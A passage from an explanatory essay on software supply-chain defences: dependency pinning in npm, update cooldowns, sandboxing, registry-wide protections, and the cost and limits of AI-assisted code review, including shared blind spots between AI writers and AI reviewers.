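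A supplier that can't review hundreds of packages can at least refuse unexpected changes. Many security specialists recommend pinning, or requiring one exact version of each direct dependency instead of accepting a range. A study by He and colleagues tested how well pinning works on npm.

They took 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories and worked out which dependencies npm would have installed for each at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. Then they changed every manifest to pin the direct dependencies and worked out the installed dependencies again. In both cases they assumed nobody updated anything by hand.

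| Average per project | Original manifest | All direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new releases automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |

Pinning closed only about 1% of the links through which a malicious release could arrive, and projects ended up with 27% more dependencies with known vulnerabilities. It closed so few links because a project can pin only the dependencies listed in its own manifest, and most of the open links are in other projects' manifests.

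Pinning can even add new links. If a project pins version 1.2.0 of a package and one of its dependencies needs 1.3.0 or later, npm installs both versions, along with everything each one needs. In the researchers' statistical model, this effect outweighs the benefit of pinning once a project has more than 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub repositories had more than that. Most other package managers allow only one version of a package, so pinning would be more likely to cause conflicts than to add links.

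*Pinning Is Futile* calls only the pinning of direct dependencies futile. For finished applications it recommends a lockfile, which also locks the versions of transitive dependencies, but only 44% of the GitHub repositories had saved a shared one. A lockfile would protect the hospital's program between updates. But an npm package can't pass its lockfile on, so the versions the calendar library locks don't affect what the reminder tool installs.

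A separate simulation used a network of 1,566,434 npm packages with 7,873,239 dependency links to test how well a few maintainers could protect everyone else. A simulated attacker compromised one of the 1,000 packages whose loss would affect the most downloads, and on average this affected 1.93% of all npm downloads. The researchers then assumed that the maintainers of selected packages pinned their dependencies, checked every update immediately and never missed a malicious one.

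| Packages defended | Reduction in risk if they pin direct dependencies | Reduction if they could pass all their pinned versions on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.21% | 51.34% |
| 100 | 30.09% | 75.81% |

The results in the right-hand column would require a new feature in npm. With that feature, 100 careful maintainers could cut the average damage from 1.93% of downloads to about 0.47%.

The best packages to defend were those with many downloads that also lay on many dependency paths. This is another ranking, but it picks gatekeepers instead of the packages most worth attacking. In the earlier example, the maintainers of the web framework could stop a bad release of the hobby library before it reached the hospital. The figures are probably optimistic, since no real reviewer is instant and infallible, and He and colleagues present them as a first exploration. The simulation also covers only malicious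 releases, and a gatekeeper who reliably recognised stolen passwords might still miss the comma bug.

### Waiting before an update

A project can also wait a few days before accepting new releases. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added this option between September 2025 and February 2026, including npm and Python's pip. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that Rust's Cargo had an experimental version by August 2026, while Go and NuGet had only open proposals.

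The best available count of incidents a delay would have stopped is informal. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a developer writing as daniakash reviewed 21 well-known incidents between 2018 and 2026 and judged that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 and shortened exposure in two more. The wait would not have helped with event-stream, whose malicious code went unnoticed for about two months. By the same reasoning, it would have stopped the infected keyv releases, which were available for hours, but not xz, whose backdoor lasted 34 days.

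Well-known incidents may not be typical, and daniakash says this wasn't a controlled study. GitHub bases its case for a three-day wait partly on a review of 21 incidents that appears to be the same one, so the two sources probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Datadog found that even a one-day wait would have blocked the compromised axios releases. According to the abstract of a 2026 conference talk hosted by OpenSSF, nobody had yet done an evidence-based analysis of how long the wait should be.

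Waiting also delays good releases. During Log4Shell, attackers were searching the internet for vulnerable systems within days, so waiting a week for the fix would have been dangerous. Tools can exempt security fixes from the wait. Cargo has the developer request the new version by name, which she can do only if she knows she needs it.

Waiting protects much less against honest mistakes than against malware. A registry deletes malware once somebody reports it, so a user who waits never receives it. But a maintainer who finds a bug normally publishes a repaired version and may leave the faulty one available. Chardet 7.0.0 came out on 2 March 2026, and the fix for its misread manifests came out on 4 March. A project that always waited seven days could have installed the faulty release on 9 March and the repair on 11 March. It would still have had the bug for two days, a week later, unless its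 developers had read about the problem in the meantime.

Delays also depend on other people finding the problem first. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes this objection, while promoting the company's own product for inspecting releases. If everyone waited a week, fewer users would notice odd behaviour on the first day, though security companies would still scan new packages. An attacker could also write code that does nothing until the wait is over. Scanners would then have more time to find the code before it ran, but a delay that relied on victims raising the alarm would fail.

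### Limiting what a package can do

Isolation can work even when nobody recognises a bad release. A sandbox that also covered installation would have kept a worm like Shai-Hulud from collecting a developer's keys, though isolation wouldn't correct the comma bug.

Isolation works less well for a package that needs access to function. LiteLLM, for example, has to handle keys and reach the internet to send requests to language models. The benefit of isolation is also hard to quantify, because the review of 21 incidents considered only delays.

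### The same minimum for every package

All the defences so far leave each adopter to protect itself. A registry can instead protect everyone at once, by requiring two-factor logins from every maintainer, as PyPI did, or by scanning every upload for malware. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, and nobody had to rank those packages before finding them.

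Universal protection suits the way agents now install software, because few people would look up the importance of each package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. The measurements come from Bloom Security, which sells protection for such installations.

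But a fault in a universal protection can affect everyone who relies on it. npm's trusted publishing lets a project's automated build release packages without a stored key. Bloom also found that it identified a GitHub repository by its name instead of its permanent identity number, so someone who gained control of an old name could have published as the original project. The flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The publishing system is itself shared software with very high inherited criticality, so it deserves correspondingly careful review.

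Strong logins and provenance also leave the code itself unchecked, as the keyv attack showed. To catch ordinary mistakes in every package, a person or a tool has to read the code in all of them.

### AI audits and the price of a review

AI systems can now find serious flaws in code that experts have studied for decades. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system. OpenSSL would be in the top tier of any sensible ranking of critical software.

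A count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws the system missed. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a better idea of this because its organisers had planted the flaws. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, roughly four in five, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones that the organisers hadn't known about. The average task cost about $152. The systems were looking for security flaws in large programs, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would notice a misread comma. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

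Even at that price, reviewing everything would be expensive. About 100,000 new packages appeared on npm in May 2026, and auditing each for $152 would cost about $15 million a month, not counting updates. But a forty-line parser needs much less work than a competition task. At $1 per package, auditing them all would cost $100,000 a month, which a registry's sponsors might well pay.

In the earlier model, a review that cost 5 units was worthwhile only for packages with an inherited criticality above 500. If an equally good review costs 0.005 units, the threshold falls to 0.5. Even a hobby library with no dependents and stakes of 1 is then worth reviewing, so nobody needs tiers to decide which packages an AI should read.

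People still have to deal with what the AI finds. If it raises a false alarm about one new package in ten, and each takes half an hour to dismiss, npm's new packages alone would create 5,000 hours of work a month, mostly for volunteers. Nesbitt calls finding the vulnerabilities "the easy part" in a description of Scrutineer, a scanner meant to avoid flooding maintainers. Cheap AI review could remove the need to choose what to read, but people would still have to choose which findings to answer first, and inherited criticality is a sensible basis for that choice. Systems that also write and test repairs would reduce the work, but a maintainer would still have to decide whether to accept each repair.

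### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same things

AI review is also less useful when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose AI-written code contains 1,000 faults and a reviewer catches nine in ten. One review leaves 100, and a second, independent review leaves 10.

Now suppose that half the faults are in a shared blind spot, where the reviewer catches only one in five. The first review leaves 50 ordinary faults and 400 shared ones, and the second leaves 5 and 320. After two reviews, 325 faults remain instead of 10, and nearly all of them are the kind the model tends to repeat in unrelated projects. More reviews by the same model would make the code look better checked but would not change this result much.

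The proportions here are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for code review. Models from different companies tend to share errors, so switching to another company's model may help less than hoped. Using a different method is safer than using a different model. A tool that feeds thousands of unusual inputs to a program can test inputs the writer forgot without anyone having to guess which ones they are. Blanchard compared the new chardet's output with that of older versions, which would reveal a difference even if Claude could not have predicted it.

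Some faults can't be found by reviewing the package alone. If the parser's documentation says that commas separate thousands, then reading "1,5h" as fifteen hours is odd but arguably correct. A reviewer who knows only the package might approve it, but shouldn't after learning that nurses in Munich, who use a comma as the decimal point, will type the durations. An AI reviewer could know this, but only if the supplier ran it on the whole hospital program and described the program's users. Even excellent universal review therefore can't fully replace review by the adopter.

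### Who pays, and for what

| Approach | Who pays | What it catches best | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking packages | Funders and registries | Weak accounts and tired maintainers at widely used packages | Public data reflect the real stakes |
| Inheritance under safety standards | The product's maker | Faults that matter in that product, including wrong results | The maker knows its components and what it uses them for |
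| Due diligence under EU law | The product's maker, from December 2027 | Security flaws in components | Authorities can recognise poor diligence |
| Lockfiles | The application's developers | Unexpected releases | Somebody installs security fixes promptly |
| Delayed updates | Every user, through later fixes | Malicious releases that last only hours or days | Somebody else notices first |
| Isolation | The product's maker | Theft of keys and data | The package can work without the access |
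| Universal logins and provenance | Registries and maintainers | Stolen passwords and releases built elsewhere | The person behind the account is honest |
| Universal AI review | Registries or AI companies, plus maintainers' time | Faults visible in the code itself | The reviewer doesn't share the writer's blind spots |

It makes sense for the product's maker to pay for much of this, because it earns money from the product and knows the stakes. But makers that work separately repeat one another's reviews, and a small maker may do them badly. A registry can do a task once for everybody, so it should handle work that doesn't depend on how the code is used, such as securing accounts and scanning for malware. The maker still has to determine what a duration means in a hospital.

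Most of the protections in the table work on packages, so they don't cover a forty-line duration parser that the supplier's developers get from an AI model and paste into the program. IEC 62304 would still apply if the program were a medical device, because a part of the program inherits the program's safety class wherever the code came from. The supplier would also have to specify and test the parser as its own code rather than treat it as somebody else's software.
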